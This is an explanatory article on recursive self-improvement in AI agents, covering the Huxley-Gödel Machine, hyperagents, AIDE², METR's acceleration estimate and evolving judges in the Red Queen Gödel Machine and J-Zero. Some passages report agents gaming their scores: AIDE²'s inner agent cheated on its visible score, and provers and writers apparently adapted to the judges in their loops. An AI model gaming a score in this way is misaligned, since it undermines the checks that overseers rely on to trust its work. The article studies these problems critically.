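OpenAI's RSI Index, named after recursive self-improvement, covers work such as debugging research systems, speeding up GPU programs and running machine-learning experiments, according to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an overview in Chinese. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent on the index in July 2026, up from 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The newer model is therefore more useful in AI research, but the index doesn't measure whether a system the model has improved will be better at making the next improvement.

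### A weaker parent with better offspring

Suppose the first version of a coding agent solves 20 of 60 tasks and produces two new versions, A and B, which each produce two more versions. The numbers are invented.

```
First version: 20 of 60
├── A: 30 of 60
│   ├── A1: 27 of 60
│   └── A2: 24 of 60
└── B: 24 of 60
    ├── B1: 30 of 60
    └── B2: 36 of 60
```

Version A retries failed repairs, which helps it with tasks immediately but doesn't improve its later edits. Version B keeps a record of which past edits worked. The record takes up space in its prompt and makes it fail a few more tasks, but its next edits are better, and its offspring B2 becomes the best agent in the tree. The DGM's rule for picking parents would still make A almost twice as likely as B to be picked next, because A has the higher score and both have two working offspring.

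With only 60 tasks per version, luck could also produce differences of this size. That is a reason to look at the results of a whole family rather than one version.

### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents

Wang and colleagues, whose team includes Schmidhuber, built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) around this idea. They call a version together with all its descendants a *clade*, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. What they would like to know about a version *a* is its clade-metaproductivity:

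CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], over all versions a′ in the clade of a when the run ends

U(a′) is the success rate of version a′, and E means the expected value. CMP is therefore the score that the best member of the family can be expected to reach. Nobody can know this in advance, so HGM estimates it from the results so far:

estimated CMP(a) = S(a) / (S(a) + F(a))

S(a) and F(a) are the total successes and failures of all agents in the clade. In the invented tree, A's clade has solved 81 of 180 tasks, or 45 percent, and B's has solved 90, or 50 percent, so parent B now ranks above parent A, reversing their earlier order.

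An estimate from a few tests may be wrong, so HGM uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, instead of always picking the version with the highest estimate. For each version, it draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters τ(1 + S) and τ(1 + F), then picks the version with the largest number. A clade with few results has draws that vary more around its estimate, so it can still be picked when that estimate is low.

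The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and rises as the budget is spent, which makes the draws less random. If A and B were the only candidates, B would win about 83 percent of draws at the start, 91 percent with half the budget left, and over 99 percent with a tenth left.

HGM also decides at each step whether to create a new version or test an existing one. It creates one only if the number of task attempts so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. That allows about 16 versions after 100 attempts and 55 after 800. Otherwise, it uses Thompson sampling on each version's own record to choose which one to test, one task at a time. The DGM gives each new version a block of tests, so it can keep testing a version that has failed nine tasks in a row.

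### How well scores predict descendants

Wang and colleagues tested whether a version's own score predicts how well its descendants do. After the searches had finished, they took the best score among each version's descendants and correlated it with the number each method uses to pick parents. They included SICA, another coding agent that edits itself. The weighted figures count versions with more test results more heavily.

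| Basis for picking parents | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (DGM) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade results (HGM) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the descendants' best scores. The clade results are better in every column, though the unweighted lead on SWE-bench is small. Wang and colleagues avoided circularity by calculating HGM's estimate without the version's own results or the whole branch that contained its best descendant.

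The weak correlations for a version's own score could come from noise rather than from a difference between doing tasks well and improving. A score from a few dozen tasks is noisy, and noise weakens a correlation even when true ability predicts the offspring's performance perfectly. Clade results pool many more attempts, which would reduce the noise and strengthen the correlation even if parents and children differed only by luck. The best score in a family also tends to rise with the number of descendants, because each additional version is another chance at a lucky score.

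CMP also measures how well a family of agents performs, not how much its improver contributes. A version with a good program passes that program on to its children, so they can score well even if that version edits no better than its own parent did. CMP is therefore a sensible guide when searching for a strong final agent, but it is less suitable as evidence of recursive self-improvement.

### What the better guide achieved

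Wang and colleagues gave each method the same starting agent and up to 800 task attempts. In the SWE-bench runs, GPT-5 made the edits and GPT-5-mini attempted the tasks. In the Polyglot runs, a large version of the open model Qwen3-Coder made the edits and a small version attempted the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench score | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
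| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, SICA broke down after 360 attempts because its prompts had become too long for the model. HGM solved 34 tasks and the DGM solved 32. The Polyglot percentages fit 18 and 16 tasks out of 59, so HGM seems to have led by two tasks there as well. Such small differences could easily be due to chance. The DGM and SICA chose the version with the highest average score as their final agent, while HGM chose the one with the best pessimistic estimate, which offers some protection against lucky scores.

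The saving in CPU-hours is much larger, by a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot. But HGM and the DGM had the same limit on attempts, and Wang and colleagues credit the saving to HGM starting another edit or test whenever a processor becomes free. The saving is therefore evidence that HGM schedules its work efficiently, but not that its agents are better at improving themselves.

A longer run gives better evidence that the final agent is good at its work. HGM started from a stronger agent, made 8,000 attempts on the full SWE-bench Verified, and raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that the search had not used. With GPT-5-mini, the starting agent solved 34.8 percent and the final one 40.1 percent, or about 11 more tasks. SWE-agent, a scaffold designed by people, solved one task fewer than the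 final agent when both used GPT-5-mini and one more when both used GPT-5.

### What the Gödel machine proof assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. In their setting, a Gödel machine sees a parent, its child and the remaining budget, and decides whether to accept the child. The proof needs four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance matters, so nothing earned or lost during the run counts.
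- Tests are repeatable, and earlier ones don't affect later results.
- Finding a proof uses none of the budget.
- Every edit costs exactly one unit of the budget.

The first two suit a coding benchmark well, because developers usually want the best agent at the end and can reset the test environment. The third removes what made Schmidhuber's machine impractical. His machine runs only once, without resets, and working on proofs takes time it could have used to earn rewards.

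The proof also requires the true CMP, which would already show how promising each family was. HGM only estimates CMP, by averaging past results. The theorem gives a reason to aim for CMP, but it doesn't guarantee that a search guided by the estimate will behave anything like a Gödel machine.

### Making the improver editable

HGM, like the DGM, assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself. This assumption depends on the fact that both the tasks and the self-editing are coding work. An agent that practices writing poetry could get much better at it without getting better at editing its own program.

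*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for this overlap by putting the improver inside the program that the agent can edit. A *hyperagent* has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left. At the start, it is little more than a model with two tools and an instruction that lets it change anything. The underlying model never changes, and people still set the rule for picking parents.

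On Polyglot, this freedom brought no advantage over the DGM. Across five runs of 80 rounds, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, while the DGM went from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The DGM's fixed diagnosis step was written for coding, so learning a new one may have offered little gain.

The team then used two tasks that have little to do with repairing software. In one, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search, the agent wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, it had to write a reward that made the robot raise its body as high as possible, which the robot does best by learning to jump.

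The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.71 (0.59–0.75) | 0.37 (0.36–0.44) |
| Improver frozen | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) | 0.21 (0.18–0.35) |
| No archive | 0.00 (0.00–0.56) | 0.12 (0.00–0.35) |
| Original DGM | 0.00 (0.00–0.51) | 0.00 (0.00–0.09) |
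| DGM adapted by hand | 0.59 (0.57–0.65) | 0.35 (0.31–0.39) |

In the frozen condition, the starting meta agent made every edit, and later versions could change only how they did the tasks. The full system did better than this, which is the evidence that its meta agent got better at making improvements. When people rewrote the DGM's diagnosis step for the new tasks, most of the full system's advantage over the DGM disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant. The hyperagents had therefore done roughly what people did by rewriting that step.

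The zero scores make the gap look more impressive than it is. Paper review has only two possible answers, so guessing would score far above zero. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and part of the rise to 0.71 came from fixing that. The frozen improver scored zero in at least three of five 100-round runs, so it was extremely weak. The experiment shows that a poor improver can become competent by editing itself, which is easier than making a good improver better.

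### Moving a learned improver to a new subject

Zhang and colleagues also ran something close to the direct test. They measured an improver by *improvement@k*, the gain in test score from the agent it starts with to the best agent it produces in up to k attempts. The improver stays fixed while it works, so the score excludes any gains from improving itself along the way. Performance on a separate set of tasks determines which new agent counts as best.

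The new task was to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, with human experts' grades as the correct answers. The team chose the hyperagents whose descendants had improved most in the earlier runs on papers and robots, giving less weight to gains by more distant descendants. They then transferred the whole program, only one part of it, or nothing.

| What the new run received | Gain after 50 rounds | 95 percent interval |
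|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Learned task agent | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Learned improver | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The learned improver accounts for almost all of the gain. On its own, it did as well as the complete program, so inherited skill at the task can't explain the gain. Improvers from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing on the same test, which suggests they depended on what people had written for the earlier subjects.

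Some of what the hyperagents learned is ordinary good practice. They wrote code to track scores across versions, and they kept notes of a kind that would help with almost any subject. One hyperagent noted that version 64 had judged 61 percent of papers correctly, while version 66 accepted 94 percent of them and was right only 52 percent of the time. It attributed the drop to an overcorrection in version 65 and planned clearer grounds for rejection.

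The starting agent in this test also scored zero because of its output format. An improver that had already dealt with that problem in paper review could have a large advantage, so it would be fairer to start with an agent whose format had been fixed by hand. Still, the learned improver reached 0.63, close to the 0.67 scored by ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people designed for this benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also ran each method only five times. With five pairs, the exact two-sided form of their significance test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so their p-values below 0.05 must come from a one-sided test or an approximation. This hardly matters when the gains are 0.63 and 0.00, but it does when the results are close.

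In longer runs, where the improver could keep editing itself for 200 rounds, hyperagents that started with what they had learned elsewhere reached 0.64 and those that started from nothing reached 0.61, a difference that is not significant. Zhang and colleagues note that gains become harder as scores rise, and they take the result as support for the possibility that improvements compound. A simpler reading is that the learned improver gives a new run a head start, and a run without it catches up by learning similar things.

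They also combined a learned improver with ProofAutoGrader. After another 200 rounds, ProofAutoGrader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. This test was harder because ProofAutoGrader had no broken format to fix, and the gain was correspondingly smaller.

Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The tasks and scoring method stayed fixed, which limited what the agents could learn. The next section covers an attempt to remove that limit, described in University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026).

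### AIDE² and the next round

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, announced AIDE² in July 2026. In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which does the research tasks. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that after eight days without human help, the inner agent outperformed one that experts had tuned by hand for two years. The system tried 100 rewrites, rejected about 90 percent of them and produced seven successive improvements. The inner agent also improved on tasks that the search had not used.

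The comparison of eight days with two years is in calendar time. It leaves out the cost of the rewrites and their tests, and it reveals little about how many hours the experts worked.

The inner agent could try to game the score it saw during its research, but the outer loop judged each rewrite by a hidden score, so a trick that raised only the visible score gave a rewrite no advantage. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the rate of gaming fell from 63 to 34 percent. Selection reduced the cheating without a rule against each trick. But 34 percent is still high, and someone needs to check the results of an agent that cheats that often.

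Weco defines levels of self-improvement, which iCompaas summarizes. At Level 1, a system improves itself more efficiently than people improve the same system by hand. Evidence for this must include a fair human baseline, several improvements in a row, gains on more than one benchmark, and fixed budgets. At Level 2, which Weco calls "ignition", a newer version must be better at improving the system than its predecessor when both have the same budget.

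Weco claims only Level 1. To test for Level 2, it gave the outer agent's job to AIDE47, one of the improved versions, and found that it was "not asymptotically better". AIDE47 could still have made faster progress at first, because "asymptotically" refers to where a search ends up after a long time. The hyperagents showed a similar pattern, with a large lead after 50 rounds and no clear lead after 200. Weco's result may have come from rewarding the inner agent for doing research tasks, since rewriting another agent may need different skills.

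A head start is useful because it saves rounds and therefore compute. But self-improvement accelerates only if each improver goes further than the one before, or at least reaches the same point faster, over many generations. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed the field in September and found that some systems had improved how they produce later changes in limited settings, but none had reliably accelerated.

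### Evidence from a whole laboratory

The largest measured acceleration comes from a whole company rather than a single agent. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluation group, spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the group. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other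 developers' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, better models are helping to produce better models, which is the kind of feedback that the agent experiments look for. But people at Anthropic choose the research directions, judge the results and decide what to train, so the estimate can't show how well Claude would improve itself alone. Testing that would require comparing an older and a newer Claude, each improving the same system on the same budget, with nobody stepping in when it went wrong.

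## Raising the test as the agent improves

To track an agent over a long run, researchers need a test that stays the same throughout and can distinguish a good version from a slightly better one. Few fixed tests stay that sensitive for long. Suppose the early versions of a coding agent solve between 40 and 70 of 100 tasks, and a month later every new version solves between 97 and 99. The remaining differences are mostly luck, so the search has almost no basis for choosing between versions. The developers can switch to harder tasks, of which the latest version solves 55. But that score can't be compared with a 70 on the old test, so to measure the improvement they would have to run the old versions on the new tasks.

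In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had one agent write research papers and another review them. With a fixed reviewer, the search ended with all 75 papers accepted, so a better writer could not have scored higher. They therefore replaced the reviewer during the run, but this created another problem because the earlier scores came from a reviewer that was no longer in use.

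### Novel and learnable, but for whom?

A test that gets harder as the agent improves is meant to support open-ended improvement. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what comes next. The system is open-ended for that observer if its results are both novel and learnable.

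Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting result number T after seeing the first t results, and let E stand for the expected value. Then

novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that something even harder to predict always comes later. Learnability means that seeing more of the earlier results makes any given later one easier to predict. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a research student follows another laboratory's papers. New papers keep surprising the student, but less than they would have without the earlier ones.

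A television showing random noise fails this test. The observer soon learns how the dots are distributed, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other, so the novelty ends. If someone keeps switching to channels with unrelated kinds of noise, the novelty may continue, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

In a solved game such as tic-tac-toe, an agent's strategies improve until it plays perfectly, and then nothing new appears. Whether a Go agent is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as open-ended for expert players, who kept losing to its new strategies and could improve by studying them. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never find a strategy new. An average player would find many strategies new but at some point could no longer learn from them. Their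 definition ignores the system's goal, so it can include a game-playing agent, which the stricter sense of "open-ended" excludes by requiring no preset goal.

A growing skill library like Voyager's could pass or fail, depending on what the observer tries to predict. Suppose the library contains programs for making an iron helmet, chestplate and leggings. An observer who predicts the next item will expect iron boots, and a hundred more programs like these would add little novelty. A program that combines old skills in a way the observer didn't foresee but can understand would be better evidence, though counting programs wouldn't distinguish it from the others.

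In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026), whether an agent's idea counts as new depends on the measure. The finer measure counts an idea as new whenever the agent changes a setting to a value it hasn't tried. The coarser one requires the agent to change a setting, or a combination of settings, that it hasn't changed before. A separate measure counts ideas that depart from existing knowledge, since an idea can be new to the agent but already known to others.

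Anyone who claims that an agent is open-ended therefore has to name the observer. Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to choose the error measure without knowing the system, because otherwise the observer could ignore the system's results and still call it open-ended. Once the observer is fixed, an experiment can measure open-endedness by having people, a language model or a statistical model make the predictions. The claim also needs a time limit, since no finite run can prove that something less predictable will always follow. For AdA, an agent that trained on variants of simulated tasks, novelty began to level off after about a month.

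It also matters whether the observer stays outside the system. Hughes and colleagues use the term *proxy observer* for one whose judgments influence what the system does next, and a system can exploit such an observer. *OMNI* (2023) warns that an agent rewarded for novelty may generate many solutions that look different but are all trivial. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a language model instead reads the logs of a simulated world afterward and looks for new behavior, so the agents can't see or optimize for its judgments.

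### Counting challenges that were created and solved

An earlier measure, from *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), doesn't require anyone to judge what is interesting. The paper improved a system that invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains the walkers to cross them. The system randomly changes courses that the walkers already handle well, discards the new courses that are too easy or too hard, and keeps those that differ most from earlier courses. It also occasionally tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better.

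Their measure is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the walkers the run has produced so far, and if a walker eventually solves it. These conditions exclude courses that existing walkers have already mastered and courses that are impossible.

The original system's count leveled off after about 20,000 rounds because it ran out of new courses to make from its few kinds of obstacle. The enhanced system generates its landscapes with small neural networks that can grow more complex. Its count was still rising after 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues expect this count to flatten too, once the system can't generate any new landscapes that a walker could physically cross.

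*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) treats a rising count as a sign that the environments are novel and interesting, but the two conditions don't guarantee that. A system could keep the count rising by making the same stump a centimeter taller each time the walkers learned to clear it. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) objects that ANNECS does not measure how interesting or novel a task is, and proposes a version meant to fix this. Someone or something must then decide what is interesting, so the measure again depends on an observer. The count also depends on how well a system trains its walkers, because better-trained walkers can solve courses that another system's walkers would not.

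### Freezing the judge between checkpoints

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) is named after the biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. Each version in its archive contains agents that do the work (such as a paper writer), judges (such as a reviewer), and a meta agent that can edit all of them, including itself. RQGM picks parents by their descendants' results, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, and adds a procedure for changing the judges.

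Between two checkpoints, one frozen reviewer scores every writer, so the scores from that period are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces other reviewers and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. The anchor for paper reviewing is 100 papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted. At the next checkpoint, the reviewer that did best on the anchor replaces the frozen one.

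RQGM compares reviewers cautiously, ranking them by the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts on the anchor. Suppose the current reviewer has been right 80 times out of 100, and a challenger 9 times out of 10. The challenger has the higher success rate, but its 5th percentile is about 0.64 and the current reviewer's is 0.73, so the current reviewer stays. If the challenger reached 90 out of 100, its 5th percentile would be 0.84 and it would replace the current reviewer.

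After a reviewer is replaced, RQGM erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the other scores, such as software test results. It also keeps the papers, so the new reviewer can score them without the agents writing them again. When Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place, a new reviewer barely changed the ranking of versions, and the rank correlation with the old order stayed at 0.90 or higher.

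As a result, scores can be compared only within a period. To compare writers from different periods, the researchers have the same outside reviewers score the best writer from each period.

### Why the gaps between checkpoints grow

Each replacement can make every earlier judge's score obsolete, so frequent replacements could cost more than the search itself. RQGM places its checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, doubling each time. A checkpoint after c evaluations can require at most c new scores. If the run has a budget of B evaluations and the last checkpoint comes after 2^Q of them, the total is at most

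1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^Q = 2^(Q+1) − 1 < 2B

The rescoring therefore never takes more than twice the original number of evaluations, B, however long the run is. If each checkpoint comes ρ times as far into the run as the previous one, the limit is ρB/(ρ − 1).

With a checkpoint every h evaluations, the total would be h + 2h + 3h and so on, or about B²/(2h). Doubling the length of the run would then quadruple the rescoring. For the main runs, which had a budget of 12,288 evaluations, the most that each schedule could require is:

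| Checkpoints | Maximum number of new scores |
|---|---|
| Doubling each time | 16,383 |
| Every 100 evaluations | about 750,000 |
| After every evaluation | about 75.5 million |

The actual number is lower because RQGM sometimes keeps the old judge and rescores a version only when the search returns to that version.

The drawback is that the judge rarely changes late in the run. After the checkpoint at 8,192 evaluations, the next would come at 16,384, which is past the end, so the last third of the budget relies on a single judge. In a blog post about the system, Iacob and colleagues count this as a benefit, because the later, better judges guide the search for longer. But if the agents find a weakness in the last judge, the run has no checkpoint left at which to replace it with a better one.

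### Results in coding, papers and proofs

The baseline in these experiments is a similar search that never changes its judges. In coding, paper writing and proof writing, each method had only one main run per benchmark.

Software tests already check the agent's work in coding, so RQGM adds a code reviewer as a second check. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, its best agent solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1 percent) and the baseline's best agent solved 21 (75.0 percent), a difference of only two tasks. On Polyglot, RQGM's best agent solved 119 of 166 tasks and the baseline's solved 116, but the baseline needed 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens to find its agent.

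The DeepSWE reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little to the result. RQGM replaced the reviewer 11 times, and every reviewer listed before the last accepted more than four-fifths of the code changes that failed the tests. The search had found its best coding agent after only three replacements. The last reviewer accepted 21 percent of failing changes, but it also accepted only 35 percent of those that passed. Improving the reviewer may have helped indirectly, since 83 percent of the accepted code edits affected code shared by the coding agent and the reviewer or changed both.

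Iacob and colleagues also tried making the task harder instead of changing the judge. They reused the robot task from the hyperagents experiments, in which the final test is jumping, and put increasingly wide obstacles in the walking robot's path during the search. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five in which the walking task stayed the same.

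Paper writing has no verifier. Four model reviewers each judged 100 papers by each writer and 100 human-written papers. The table gives the percentage they accepted.

| Reviewer | Human-written | Baseline writer | Best RQGM writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's prompt | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| From the original hyperagents | 25 | 12 | 40 |
| From the baseline search | 45 | 64 | 86 |
| From the RQGM search | 32 | 10 | 31 |

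On average, the four reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of the best RQGM writer's papers and 21.8 percent of the baseline writer's. Without RQGM's own reviewer, the averages are 43.7 and 25.7 percent. The search used 222 million tokens to find this writer, about five times as many as the baseline, but another RQGM writer reached 38.8 percent after 45 million. The reviewers disagree widely about the same papers, and no human reviewed them. The experiment shows that the writer got better at satisfying model reviewers, which may not mean that its papers improved.

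The results for mathematical proofs are weaker. Three graders scored each prover on 20 olympiad problems, with up to 7 points per proof.

| Prover | Average score | Average without RQGM's grader | Full marks from ProofAutoGrader | Full marks from baseline's grader | Full marks from RQGM's grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by people | 4.07 | 4.08 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Baseline | 3.73 | 3.60 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
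| Best from RQGM | 4.33 | 4.03 | 8 | 9 | 12 |

RQGM's best prover has the highest average only if the panel includes the grader that evolved with it. Without that grader, it scores slightly below the human-designed prover. Its lead over the baseline is about as large as the standard error of a single average, and finding it took four times as many tokens. An RQGM prover found after 38 million tokens did no better than the baseline.

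One possible reason is that RQGM's prover adapted to its grader, since a proof counted as a success during the search only if the current grader gave it full marks. RQGM's grader gave its prover full marks on 12 problems, while the other two graders gave it full marks on 8 and 9. All three graders agreed on the number of full marks for each of the other two provers. Adaptation would be expected to produce this pattern, but with 20 problems the difference could also be chance.

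The grader itself did improve. It was more accurate on the held-out human grades than the baseline's best grader, and the search found it using a third as many tokens. In a separate experiment with a different model, the advantage was small. The full system's grader agreed with 67.3 percent of human grades, compared with 65.7 percent for a grader from a search with a fixed judge.

In the three main runs with GPT-5.5, scoring the versions used 65 to 69 percent of the tokens, and writing new ones used 18 to 23 percent. These counts weight output tokens five times as heavily as input tokens. The full DeepSWE run used 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 2.5 billion for the baseline, but its best coding agent appeared after only 0.6 billion.

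A cheaper model can do much of this work. For paper reviewing, Iacob and colleagues kept GPT-5.5 to write the edits but ran the agents being tested on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Accuracy stayed almost the same, and the search cost fell to about a thirteenth. Their figures imply that lower prices alone cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6. The rest of the saving came from finding a good reviewer with fewer tokens, which might not happen in another run.

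### What an anchor can't teach a judge

An anchor keeps a judge from drifting, because a challenger can replace the current judge only by matching the known answers better. The anchor also limits how far the judge can improve. If every comparison used all N examples with equal weight, each new judge would have to get at least one more example right than the last, so there could be at most N replacements.

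A more serious limit is that a judge gets no credit for being right where the anchor is wrong. Suppose the people who labeled the papers tended to reject careful replications of earlier results. A reviewer that correctly accepted these papers would disagree with the anchor more often, and so score lower, than one that rejected them. The anchor also provides little evidence about kinds of work it doesn't contain, which is a particular problem when the agent is supposed to produce new kinds of work.

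Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining the anchor with other objectives. They tried this with paper reviewing. After each replacement, they collected the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score then became

score = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ is the share of good anchor papers it accepts, p₋ is the share of bad ones it rejects, and r is the share of the collected papers it rejects. The reviewer chosen this way agreed with 80 percent of human decisions on held-out papers, down from 84 percent before the change. It gave up some accuracy to be stricter with machine-written papers. Whether that was a good trade depends on how many of the collected papers deserved rejection, and nobody had experts check.

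An anchor also counts as human data. A hundred labeled papers is a small set, but each new kind of work needs its own, plus separate examples for the final test.

### Training a judge without an anchor

J-Zero, the system by Chu and colleagues, trains the weights of a proposer, a solver and a judge in turn, with no anchor. The proposer gets more reward when the judge gives the solver's answers low scores, but loses reward for repetitive tasks. The system keeps the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most, and the solver trains on them to raise its scores. The solver learns by comparing its attempts at the same task under the same judge, so no old scores need to be erased.

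Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of answers for which they assume in advance which is better, because a judge that learned from its own scores could reinforce its own mistakes. In the first type of pair, they rank the solver's answer above the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer. In the second type, the proposer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the answers. They rank the combined answer above the solver's single attempt at the whole task. The judge learns to give the higher-ranked answer in each pair a higher score. Unlike R-Zero's majority votes, this method also works for creative writing and other tasks with no single right answer.

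The table shows average benchmark scores for a model with four billion weights.

| System | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Even with a frozen judge, J-Zero achieved about four-fifths of its gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones. The two variants stayed close for three rounds, then the one with the frozen judge leveled off. This supports the idea that a solver can outgrow its judge and suggests that the problem takes a few rounds to appear.

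Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check the assumed rankings. Its judgments matched the first type in 88 percent of pairs at the start and about 66 percent later, when the tasks were harder. They matched the second type in only 21 percent of first-round pairs, so most of those labels were probably wrong. Agreement on the second type passed 50 percent in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80 percent. The second type still contributed more to the final result than the first. The judge also improved on a separate benchmark for models that score answers.

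RQGM replaces its judge only when a challenger does better on human labels, whereas J-Zero updates its judge every round without such a check. Chu and colleagues do stop training when the average benchmark score starts to fall, so the benchmarks partly substitute for the check against human labels. J-Zero's judge also started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing answer-scoring model that already reflected human preferences. J-Zero's "zero data" doesn't include the human work behind that model.

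### When judges prefer machine-made work

Both systems use models to judge the work of models, and such judges often favor that work. The reviewer from RQGM's baseline search accepted between 1.4 and 1.9 times as many machine-written papers as human-written ones. The machine-written papers might have been better, so this doesn't prove bias. Iacob and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier research. In that research, models that were better at recognizing their own text favored it more, and the preference persisted even when that text was worse.

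The preference depends on the reviewer's instructions as well as its model. All four reviewers in the paper experiment ran on GPT-5.5, but the one with Sakana AI's prompt accepted 13 percent of human-written papers and at most 5 percent of the papers from any machine writer. Developers can therefore adjust an overly lenient judge by changing its instructions. RQGM's stricter reviewer accepted 32 percent of human-written papers and 29 to 31 percent of papers by RQGM's own writers. Similar rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good.

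A judge's small preference matters more inside a loop than in a single test, because every round selects the versions that benefit from it most. A final judge that wasn't used in the search can show whether an agent has only adapted to the judge it trained with. In the proof experiment, removing the partner's grader was enough to move RQGM's prover out of first place.

But an independent judge can't correct mistakes it shares with the judge in the loop. Four differently prompted copies of GPT-5.5 may all miss the same flaw. A model from another company should be less likely to give text a higher score for resembling its own, but could still score machine-written prose too highly in general.

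Human experts are a better check on that preference, though they are slower. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, evaluated models by the standards they expect of human work, and note that this takes more effort than most benchmarks. Few teams could do this for thousands of versions, but they could ask experts to compare a few finalists with human work without telling them which is which. If a team keeps changing its agent until those experts approve, their verdict becomes part of the selection, and the team needs new experts to check the result. Experts who see only the finalists also can't tell whether the judge in the loop rejected a better version earlier, unless someone tests the rejected versions in the archive.
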